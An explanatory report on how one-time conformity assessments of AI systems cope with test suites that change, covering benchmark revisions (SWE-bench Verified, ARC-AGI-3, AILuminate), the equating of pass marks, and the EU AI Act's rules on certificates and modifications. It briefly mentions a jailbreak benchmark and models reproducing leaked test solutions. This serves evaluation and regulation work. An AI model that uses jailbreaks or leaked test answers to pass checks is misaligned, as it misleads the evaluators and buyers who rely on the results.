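# How a one-time conformity assessment can work when the tests for AI systems keep changing

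## What a certificate states, and the three things that can change after it is issued

A conformity assessment is a procedure that shows whether a product, process or system meets specified requirements. Lifts, toys and pacemakers go through one before sale, and the EU's AI Act extends the practice to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The assessor examines the product once, or at long intervals, and other people then rely on the result for years. This works well as long as the test stays roughly the same while the product is in use. But researchers often revise or withdraw tests for AI systems within months, for instance because the newest models have come close to a perfect score, so a product can hold a valid certificate based on a test that nobody runs any more.

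### Who assesses, and against what

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", whether in a law, a standard or a technical specification. The requirement may be detailed or general, and laws tend to be general. For example, a law may require that a system be robust against manipulation. No laboratory can measure that as worded, so somebody has to choose a test suite for it, which consists of the tasks, the scoring method, the testing setup and the pass mark. Changing any of these four makes a new version of the suite. The suite can therefore change completely while the wording of the law stays the same.

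In the EU, the link between the two is often a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has requested. Once the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

ISO sorts assessors by their stake in the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider or a consultant working under its control checks the product. EU law calls assessment by the provider with no outside assessor "internal control", and it produces a declaration rather than a certificate. Second parties are purchasers and users, or bodies acting for them, and ISO includes regulators and government procurement offices in this group. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Only a third party can certify. Where EU law requires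 an outside assessor, this is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work. Accreditation bodies check the competence of the assessors, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the European standards organisations, describes as the last level of public control.

People most often associate certification with ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, and ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from the IAF, then the international forum of accreditation bodies. Such a certificate concerns how a company organises its work and does not show how any particular product scored on a test.

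### What the statement covers

A product certificate is a third party's written statement that a named version met named requirements when it was tested. ISO distinguishes verification, which can confirm claims about results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about a future use is plausible. A test score falls under verification, but most people who read a certificate want to know how the product will perform in the future.

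Buyers read the certificate instead of running their own tests, which they often could not do. A regulator may treat it as a reason to allow the product on the market. The provider shows it to customers and might one day show it to a court as evidence that it took reasonable care. ISO cautions, however, that the assurance in a certificate does not by itself give a contractual or other legal guarantee.

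Naming the version is also harder for AI than for a lift, and a brand name alone is not enough. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for keeping the evidence behind AI systems current, starts from the principle that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. The configuration includes the model, its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, data sources and monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out how outsiders might assess the leading AI companies, likewise recommends that each certification name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it is based on.

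### Product, test and world

Three different things can change after the assessor signs.

The product can change. If the provider retrains the model, swaps a component or adds a function, the product on sale is no longer quite the one the laboratory tested.

The test can change when someone adds harder tasks, corrects the scoring or raises the pass mark. A new assessment of the same product might then give a different result.

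The world can change when attackers invent new methods or customers use the product in new ways. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists several ways this happens to AI systems: populations shift, adversaries respond, and users change their behaviour because the system is there. AI agents, which act on their own, can also change the environment that later supplies their test data.

These changes are easy to confuse. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 AI practitioners, assessors and researchers about why assessments of AI go stale, and sorted the causes into change by accident, change through updates and change by design. The accidental group includes both flaws present in the training data from the start and shifts in the real world, although an assessor would have to respond to the two quite differently. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes finer distinctions,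 assigning each kind of change to the part it affects. Drifting data affects the system's inputs, for example, while an ageing benchmark affects the evaluation suite. The paper also points out that a claim made at release can go stale even if the system never fails a release-time test.

At the grocery service Instacart, the change was almost entirely in the world around the model. Brecker and colleagues report that the accuracy of its model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, because the pandemic suddenly changed what shoppers bought. Rerunning the old test on orders from before the pandemic would presumably have given a result close to 93% again, but that result would have been useless.

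The test and the world often change together, since new attacks are a good reason to write new test items. But either can change without the other. A test suite's maintainers may raise the pass mark from 95% to 97% when no threat has changed, and a new attack may circulate for a year before any suite includes it. In both cases the product stays the same, which creates a legal problem because legislators wrote most of the rules for cases where the product changes.

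EU product law, the clearest case, follows a 2008 template called the New Legislative Framework. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes it as a set of reference provisions applied to each sectoral act. According to the law firm Cooley's (2022) summary of the Commission's guide to these rules, a product may need a new assessment if somebody "substantially modifies" it after sale, and the first thing to check is whether its original performance, purpose or type has changed. The AI Act uses a similar trigger, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that both of the Act's assessment routes presuppose an assessment at a single point in time. EU data protection certificates last three years, with yearly checks, provided the system does not change substantially.

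An older clause goes further. *Validity of EC type examination certificate and revision of harmonised standards*, a paper on protective equipment from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, quotes the Commission's guide on the duties of notified bodies. These bodies must follow changes in the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning the level of technical knowledge and practice that assessors have to take into account, and decide whether a change calls for further investigation. The law therefore already allows for knowledge changing while a product stays the same, though the clause leaves the assessor to judge when it has changed enough to investigate.

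Re-evaluation means examining a product again because it has changed, while re-assessment means examining an unchanged product again because threats, tests or knowledge have changed. Brecker and colleagues conclude from their interviews that re-assessment of AI cannot follow a fixed schedule, and they advise against long validity periods justified only by the lack of a substantial change to the system. Their interviews date from 2022 and include only four assessors, so they are better evidence of practitioners' worries than of how often certificates fail. Even for products that do change, *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should require re-certification.

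### Legal certainty, and the case for changing the test anyway

When tests improve, the main objection to holding every product to the newest one is legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know the rules that apply to them and plan around them. The Venice Commission (2025), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has adopted an updated checklist of what the rule of law requires. The Council of Europe's *Rule of Law Checklist* lists accessible and foreseeable law, stability, legitimate expectations and a bar on retroactive rules under legal certainty. The Venice Commission's page *The Rule of Law Checklist* lists equal treatment separately, under equality and non-discrimination.

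These are standards for states and their laws, and a test suite is not a law. But when a product cannot go on sale without a pass, whoever edits the suite has much the same power over providers as whoever edits the law, and the principles carry over fairly directly. The provider should be able to see the test before building for it. A provider that passed in March should not learn in October that it had really failed in March. (Ending a certificate on a date announced in advance is a milder step, since it leaves the past alone, though it may still upset plans that the provider had good reason to make.)

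Equal treatment is difficult when the test changes. Suppose one company passed the old version in March and its competitor faces a harder version in October. If both certificates stand, the two companies carry the same mark for passing tests of different difficulty. If the authority cancels the March certificate, the first company has to pay for a second assessment of the same product. It is hard to see how any rule could treat both companies exactly alike unless the test never changed.

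Leaving a test unchanged also causes problems, because an outdated test certifies less than its readers assume. Brecker and colleagues report a health system that analysed people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing, but when it was used on a person with a rare illness that altered their way of moving, the developers at first suspected the hardware. The test had included no such case, and readers of the good result had no way to know that.

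A bicycle lock illustrates both harms. Suppose a laboratory certifies the lock after attacking it with bolt cutters, and two years later thieves have switched to battery-powered grinders. If the laboratory keeps the old test, new buyers pay extra for protection against a tool thieves no longer use, and the word "certified" on the box is true but misleading. If the laboratory adds a grinder test and immediately cancels every old certificate, shops must stop selling locks that are as strong as they were before. The maker, who built the lock to pass the published test, takes a loss it could not have foreseen.

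An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest makes a similar complaint about medical devices. It says that manufacturers, most of them with a perfect safety record, had to meet newer basic safety standards because they were wrongly told that "state of the art" meant the latest standard. This is one author's account and gives no count of the firms affected, but it shows how a vague phrase can cause a test's requirements to keep changing.

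The conflict is sharper for AI because tests can change faster than standards are written. European standards take six years on average to write, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even in four years, a test suite revised every eighteen months would go through two new versions before a standard naming the first one was finished.

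### One system and two versions of a test

Suppose a provider sells a face-identification system for a lawful use. To be certified, the system must detect at least 95% of 400 images that someone has altered to fool it. It detects 388 of them, or 97%, on version 1 of the test suite and receives its certificate.

Eighteen months later, version 2 comes out. It keeps 240 of the old images and replaces the other 160 with images manipulated in newer ways. The provider has not changed the system. It detects 233 of the 240 retained images and 119 of the 160 new ones, for a total of 352 out of 400 (88%), which is below the pass mark of 380.

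| Images | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 240 in both versions | 233 (97%) | 233 (97%) |
| The 160 that differ | 155 (97%) | 119 (74%) |
| All 400 | 388 (97%) | 352 (88%) |

The 155 follows by subtraction, if the system gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. The whole drop of 36 detections therefore comes from the exchanged images. The system performs as it did on the day of the certificate, when it would have missed just as many of the new manipulations. It may well give less protection now, if people who want to fool it have moved on to the new methods. The 88% doesn't show whether it does, because that figure depends on how many new images the test's designers chose to include in version 2. At the same detection rates, the system would have narrowly passed a version with 36 new images and failed one with 37.

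Whether the provider still has a usable certificate depends on the rules around it, and mainly on the answers to five questions.

- **What does the certificate name?** "Detected at least 95% of the images in version 1" remains true forever. "Detects at least 95% of manipulated images" looks false once version 2 is out.
- **How long does it last?** A certificate that runs for one year would have lapsed before version 2 appeared. One that runs for five would have three and a half years left.
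- **What reopens it?** If only a change to the product can do so, the 88% has no legal effect at all.
- **Who pays for retesting?** The bill may be smaller than it looks, since results already exist for 240 of the 400 images, but only if the assessor accepts the old results.
- **What happens to assessments under way?** A competitor may have handed in its system a week before version 2 came out. It needs a transition rule, which fixes which assessments may still use the old version, and until when.

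## AI benchmarks that were replaced, and how scores carry over between versions

A benchmark is a test suite that researchers publish for comparing AI systems. It has no legal force unless a law or standard names it, so its makers can revise or drop it whenever they like. Their experience gives some idea of what a regulator would face if a certificate depended on one.

### Three recent histories

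SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and writes a change. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after software developers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the bad ones.

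In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some of the problems were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that was not in the description, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

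About 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the set, are faulty. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, as it notes in *SWE-bench Verified*. The true rate could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 problems, although a strong model solved those reliably.

OpenAI's second reason is that the problems and their solutions are public, so they end up in training data. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems.

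The two faults make each other worse. One test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that relied on the description alone would probably have failed. If the 82 faulty problems can't be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen any cannot score much above 84%, and only models that have seen some of them could reach a pass mark of 90%.

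Nobody has the authority to withdraw the benchmark. OpenAI, which sells some of the models tested on it, recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks. Epoch AI still publishes results on the old benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) began as a replacement for tests that had become too easy, such as MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which models were scoring above 90%. Its first release had 3,000 very hard questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. Models answered fewer than 10% of them correctly in the first results from Scale AI, which built the test with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

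The test has changed since then but kept its name. Scale AI explains that the test's makers removed questions that a web search could answer and replaced some of them from a reserve. Someone who sees only the name and two percentage scores, one on the original 3,000 questions and one on the current 2,500, therefore cannot tell which model did better.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup alone can affect a score. It is a collection of small games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

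Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for the same model under two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model remembers between moves and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which uses the company's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

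The argument had started in July, when OpenAI turned on two such features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of official scores to keep the comparison fair. It now publishes both kinds of result and labels each one.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The order of the leading models also depends on the harness:

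| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, because the list's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score Faisal gives. At a pass mark of 80%, all three models would pass with the adapter, but only Claude Fable 5.2 would pass without it. Readers would therefore learn very little from a certificate that gave the tasks and the pass mark but not the harness. The harness used for certification should probably be the one the customer will use, though there is a good case for using one common harness to rank companies.

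### Four reasons for a new version

These benchmarks were replaced for three reasons, and safety testing adds a fourth. Each reason has different consequences for products that passed the old version.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank systems. A saturated test can still be useful for certification, just as a brake test is still useful when every lift passes it. An authority that raises the pass mark only because every system passes is requiring more safety than before, and it should justify the change on those grounds.

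Leakage is more serious for existing certificates because it casts doubt on the original result. A system that had seen the test items may never have met the requirement, and the only way to find out is to test it on items it has not seen.

Faulty items can lower a score by rejecting good solutions, as the SWE-bench tests did, or raise it by accepting bad ones. If the laboratory kept the system's answers, it can drop the faulty items and rescore the rest without running the test again. A provider has the strongest complaint if its system narrowly failed because of items that no product could have passed.

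When new threats appear, an old test result stays true but becomes less useful, as with the bicycle lock. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate. It has also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The draft benchmark measures how far a system's safety falls from its ordinary result when it is under attack. A chatbot with a good grade on AILuminate may do badly on the jailbreak benchmark.

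Few AI benchmarks are built to last. MLCommons (2026) reports that the BenchRisk framework scored 26 benchmarks for longevity, and the median was 5 out of 100. MLCommons's own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, but the consortium expects it to degrade too.

### What a version number has to fix

If a certificate names a benchmark version, that version has to identify one exact test, which the name "SWE-bench Verified" does not do. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Omitting problems usually has a tiny effect on the score. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, the difference could reach 3.2 points, enough to determine whether a system passes. The version identifier therefore has to cover the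 exact list of tasks, the scoring method and the setup.

Epoch AI keeps a change log in which it notes whether each change is likely to affect scores. On 12 February 2026, it upgraded the software around the models, the computing environment, and the limits on how much text a model may process. It called the result version 2.0.0, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI released versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 within a month, noting for each that existing scores should not change.

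Without a log, readers have to find changes to published scores themselves. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The Next Web also corrected its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the previous model's 7.8%, which many others had also made, because the two figures came from different harnesses. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

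Test items also have to stay secret, or somebody has to keep replacing them. ARC Prize divides its tasks into a public set, a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and a private set that very few people can see. The semi-private tasks pass through the companies' servers, so some leakage is possible even though the companies agree not to keep the data. To address this, ARC Prize releases a new benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

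Keeping test prompts secret conflicts with the principle that a provider should be able to see the test before building for it. AILuminate addresses this with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. But a provider that does badly on the official test receives only a grade report and cannot see which prompts it failed. That may be acceptable for a voluntary benchmark, but it would be harder to defend if the provider lost the right to sell its product because of the result.

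The last requirement is a set of reference systems tested on both versions. Epoch AI re-ran key models on version 2.0.0 and found that the new setup had raised scores. Old models can be re-run only while they exist in their original form, so a certification body would need to keep unchanged copies.

### The rules for AILuminate

AILuminate's makers have published explicit version rules. In the official test, a chatbot answers hidden prompts covering 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of other models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's standard. *AILuminate* (2025) introduced version 1.0 after a trial version, 0.5. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported that version 1.1 added French in February 2025.

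MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow official results to be compared only if they come from the same benchmark, version and language. Anyone who quotes a grade has to give the benchmark's full name, version number and language, the system tested, and the date they looked up the result. Nobody may publish a score from the practice test.

The product also needs an exact identity. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* counts a system as a different one after any change that affects how it gets from prompt to response, even a change to one setting. The page also says that each release will note any changes to the prompts. On how long a score remains valid, MLCommons says only that every official score belongs to a specific release. A grade on version 1.0 therefore never expires, and buyers have to decide when it is too old to rely on.

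A system's grade can change even if the prompts don't, because most grades compare the system with a reference model, which MLCommons builds from the two safest small open models it has tested. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference, and "Fair" means more than one and a half times as many. Suppose the reference gives bad answers to 2% of prompts and a chatbot to 1.2%, which makes the chatbot "Good". If MLCommons later chose better reference models that fail on only 0.6%, the same chatbot would have twice as many bad answers as the reference and would drop to "Fair". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, at fewer than 0.1% bad answers. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that doing well means only that the test found no critical weakness.

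In April 2026 MLCommons announced that it would start replacing prompts whenever measurements show that they no longer work, for example because nearly every system now handles them well. It plans to use item response theory, a method from school and professional exams that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. After every change it will check the balance of topics, difficulty and language across the whole set. This should keep the test useful for longer, but it makes versioning harder. Either the version number changes each time prompts are replaced, and fewer and fewer results are comparable, or one number covers several sets of prompts and MLCommons has to show that they measure the same thing.

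### Converting a pass mark

Suppose a certification body wants to carry the 95% pass mark of the invented face-identification test over to version 2. It should first know how precise a score on 400 images is.

The 400 images are a sample from the pool of manipulated images that the laboratory might have chosen. The standard error is the typical distance between the detection rate on such a sample and the rate on the whole pool. For a rate p on n images, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 97% on 400 images, that gives √(0.97 × 0.03 / 400) ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 95.3% to 98.7%, so the example system cleared the mark, but not by much. A system that detects 94% of the whole pool would still pass by luck a little under a quarter of the time.

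This calculation treats the images as independent of one another. If the laboratory made fifty of them with the same tool, the system will tend to catch or miss them together, and the real error is larger than calculated. Chatbots and agents add more noise because they can answer the same question differently on different days. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. No fixed set of images can establish how often the system succeeds in actual use.

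Examination boards often have to compare marks from papers of unequal difficulty. One of the simplest methods is linear equating. It needs a panel of reference systems that have taken both versions, and it treats two scores as equivalent if they lie equally many standard deviations above or below the panel's average:

y = mean₂ + (sd₂ / sd₁) × (x − mean₁)

Here x is a score on version 1 and y is the equivalent score on version 2. The means and standard deviations are those of the panel's scores on each version.

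Suppose the panel averages 94% on version 1, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 86% on version 2, with a standard deviation of 5. The old pass mark of 95% is one point, or a third of a standard deviation, above the version 1 average. On version 2, a third of a standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the converted mark is 86 + (5/3) × (95 − 94) ≈ 87.7%, or 351 images out of 400.

The example system detected 352 images on version 2. It failed the original mark by 28 images and passed the converted mark with one image to spare. The standard error at 88% is about 1.6 points, or six to seven images, so a slightly different choice of images could easily have made it fail the converted mark too. The converted mark is also uncertain. If the panel had averaged 87% on version 2, the mark would have been 88.7% and the system would have failed.

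The system's score also fell relative to the panel's. Its 97% on version 1 was one standard deviation above the panel's average, and the equivalent on version 2 would be 91%. It scored only 88%, so the new manipulations lowered its score more than they lowered that of a typical panel member with the same starting score.

The method's main limit is that it preserves strictness relative to the panel but does not measure protection. Suppose the 160 new images in version 2 showed a manipulation that no existing system could detect, so every panel member scored zero on them. If the panel did as well on the 240 retained images as it had on version 1, its average would fall to about 56% and the converted mark to 57%. The example system, with 233 old images and none of the new ones, would score 58% and pass, so its certificate would cover version 2 even though it had missed every new attack.

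Equating also depends on several assumptions:

- The two versions measure the same ability.
- The panel resembles the systems that will need certificates. A panel full of old, weak systems would lower the mark.
- The reference systems stay frozen and run in the same setup both times, and nobody has trained them on either version.
- A straight line describes the relation between the two versions well enough. Near the top it breaks down. With these numbers, a perfect score on version 2 converts back to 102.4% on version 1.

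The first assumption usually holds when the makers replace leaked or faulty items with similar ones, and converting scores is then a reasonable way to be fair to providers who passed earlier. The assumption is doubtful when the new items test a new threat. Someone then has to decide how much protection to require, and they cannot derive the answer from statistics. The certification body could at least report results for the two groups of images separately. A buyer learns more from seeing that the system detects 97% of the older manipulations and 74% of the newer ones than from seeing that it scored 88% or that it passed.

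Suppose the example system's certificate followed the AILuminate rules. The provider could keep advertising its 97% score for years, provided it named version 1, the exact system tested and the date it looked up the result. It could not compare that score with a competitor's result on version 2. The rules would not require it to have the system tested on version 2, or to tell buyers about the 88% score if it did.

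## The EU AI Act: certificates and self-assessment for high-risk systems

A revision of MLCommons's AILuminate doesn't affect anyone's right to sell a chatbot. Under the EU's AI Act, however, a provider may not sell a high-risk AI system in the EU until the system has gone through a conformity assessment. The Act has detailed rules for systems that change after the assessment. To work out what happens when a new test appears but the system hasn't changed, one has to combine several provisions that mostly serve other purposes.

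### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system belongs to the Annex I group if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Both groups must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which set no pass marks and cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

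Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Providers therefore have a fixed start date but may not yet know which tests they will face.

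The postponement covers the classification of systems, the requirements, and the duties of providers. The articles on assessment and certificates are in a different part of the Act and have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they have little practical effect until the requirements also apply. The amending regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification, the rules on certificates, or the two assessment routes for Annex III systems.

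### Two routes to the market

Most Annex III systems go through internal control, which Annex VI describes. The provider checks that its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that the development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity.

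In the other route, a notified body does the checking. Under Annex VII, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 7*, the body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and examines the AI system's technical documentation. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If the AI system passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and gives any conditions on the certificate's validity.

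Article 43 determines which route a provider may take. (The European Commission's online copy, *Article 43*, still has the text from before July 2026, but only the third paragraph, on Annex I products, has changed.) Internal control is the only route for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics. A biometric provider may choose between the routes if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. It must go to a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, takes the notified body's place.

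Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. A manufacturer that can do without an outside assessor under that law may still do so, provided it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The old text applied only Annex VII's rules on examining the documentation to these products. The July amendment added the rules on assessing the quality management system and on auditing it afterwards, a change that matters for retesting.

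Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas of Annex III without new legislation. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Certificates expire and declarations do not

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system. The provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, but the notified body has to re-assess the system first. Article 44 does not specify which version of a test the body should use. The body would presumably use a current one, since renewal depends on whether the system meets the requirements now.

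Renewal is therefore the only scheduled time when an unchanged system undergoes a new test, and it may come long after the test has changed. If a test suite changes every eighteen months, a system that received a four-year certificate under version 1 would next be tested under version 3.

A notified body can also act before the certificate expires. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate, the body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. The rule applies even if the system has not changed. A failed test is not enough by itself, because the body must find that the system falls short of the Act's requirements, which do not specify any tests.

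Internal control, the weaker of the two checks before sale, produces no certificate, so there is no expiry date and nothing for a notified body to suspend. The provider must keep its declaration of conformity up to date "as appropriate", but the Act sets no interval. A recruitment system that its provider assessed in December 2027 could still be on sale ten years later under the same assessment, as long as nobody had substantially modified it.

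### When a change to the system requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to the system after sale that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the customer who already uses it. *Recital 128* seems to set a lower threshold, covering a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so it is unclear how likely the effect on compliance has to be.

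CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer takes over the provider's legal duties. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as using the system for all the retailer's vacancies, regularly retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. It is also harder to classify the change if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

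A lot depends on what the first assessment foresaw, which gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. Article 43(4) deals expressly with systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and put them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider could not, for example, write "the system may improve" and treat every later version as planned. (In the US, the Food and Drug Administration approves plans of this kind for medical devices.)

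In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. CERRE, whose series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, proposes general criteria, backed by lists of changes that do and do not count. Its draft typology covers changes to the model, to connected tools and data, to safeguards, and to the organisation around the system. Moving responsibility for monitoring from one company to another might also count. The typology does not include new attacks or new tests, because every entry is a change that somebody makes to the system or its supervision.

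These rules can discourage repairs. If attackers find a new way to fool a system, a provider that retrains it against the attack may have to go through a new assessment, possibly with a newer and harder test, while leaving the system alone does not trigger one. CERRE explains that the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules reduces this problem: software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and a new assessment need not repeat tests on unchanged parts. Planning ahead also helps, but only for the kinds of attack a provider can describe in advance.

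### A new test for an unchanged system

Publishing a test suite does not change any AI system, so it cannot be a substantial modification and does not by itself require a new conformity assessment under Article 43. The Blue Guide's criteria lead to the same answer. A new attack may well increase the risk from a product, which is one of the criteria, but somebody must also have modified the product.

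It can still have legal effects through five other provisions.

| Provision | Who has to act, or may act | Duty or power | Covers self-assessed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8: state of the art | Provider | Duty | Yes |
| Article 9: risk management | Provider | Duty | Yes |
| Article 72: post-market monitoring | Provider | Duty | Yes |
| Annex VII: audits after certification | Notified body | Duty to audit, power to test | No |
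| Article 82: compliant systems that present a risk | Market surveillance authority | Power to investigate, duty to act on what it finds | Yes |

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in a way that takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A test suite that one laboratory published last week is unlikely to qualify. It may qualify once other laboratories and purchasers use it, or once a standard includes it, but no authority announces when a test has become generally acknowledged.

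The Act also leaves open whether the relevant state of the art is the one on the day of sale or today's. EU product law usually applies the requirements in force when each individual product goes on the market. On that reading, a copy sold after version 2 has gained acceptance must meet the newer expectations, while a copy sold a year earlier need not. The EU's amending regulation gives this reading some indirect support. For systems already on sale when the Act's requirements begin to apply, it uses the date of the first unit for all later units of the same type. There would be little need for this rule if the first unit's date always counted. The reading is hard to apply to software on the provider's own servers, because customers receive no separate copies.

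**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, with regular and systematic reviews. The provider must evaluate risks that appear in its monitoring data and take suitable measures against them. For example, a provider of face identification cannot ignore a new kind of manipulation that people have started using merely because its certificate is still valid. Article 9 also requires testing before sale, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, but it does not require the provider to run the newest test suite.

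**Post-market monitoring.** Article 72 comes closest to a duty to retest. The provider must collect and analyse performance data from customers or other sources throughout the system's life, so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements. A published result on a new test suite would seem to count as data from another source.

How far this goes depends on the provider's monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. The guidance could recommend that a provider retest its system whenever a test it relied on gets a successor. Until then, a provider can leave new tests out of its plan.

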